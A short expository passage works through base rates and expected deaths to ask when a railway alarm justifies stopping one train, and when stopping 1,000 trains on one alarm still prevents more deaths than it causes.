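Suppose one check in a million involves a real hazard. Then only about one in 1,000 alarms from the single channel in the earlier table is real. If a collision would kill ten people, ignoring an alarm would cause about 0.01 deaths on average, and stopping is right as long as a stop causes fewer. An ordinary stop on an open railway causes far fewer, so the engineers who favour stopping are right about a single train, even though nearly all of its stops are needless.

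Stopping may no longer be the safer choice when one alarm stops 1,000 trains. If the hazard threatens only one of them, the average stop must cause fewer than 0.00001 deaths for the alarm to prevent more deaths than it causes, and this is harder to achieve in a mass stop because stranded people wait longer for help. If the hazard threatens all 1,000, as a dangerous fault in their shared signalling software might, the benefit grows along with the harm and a mass stop can still be right.
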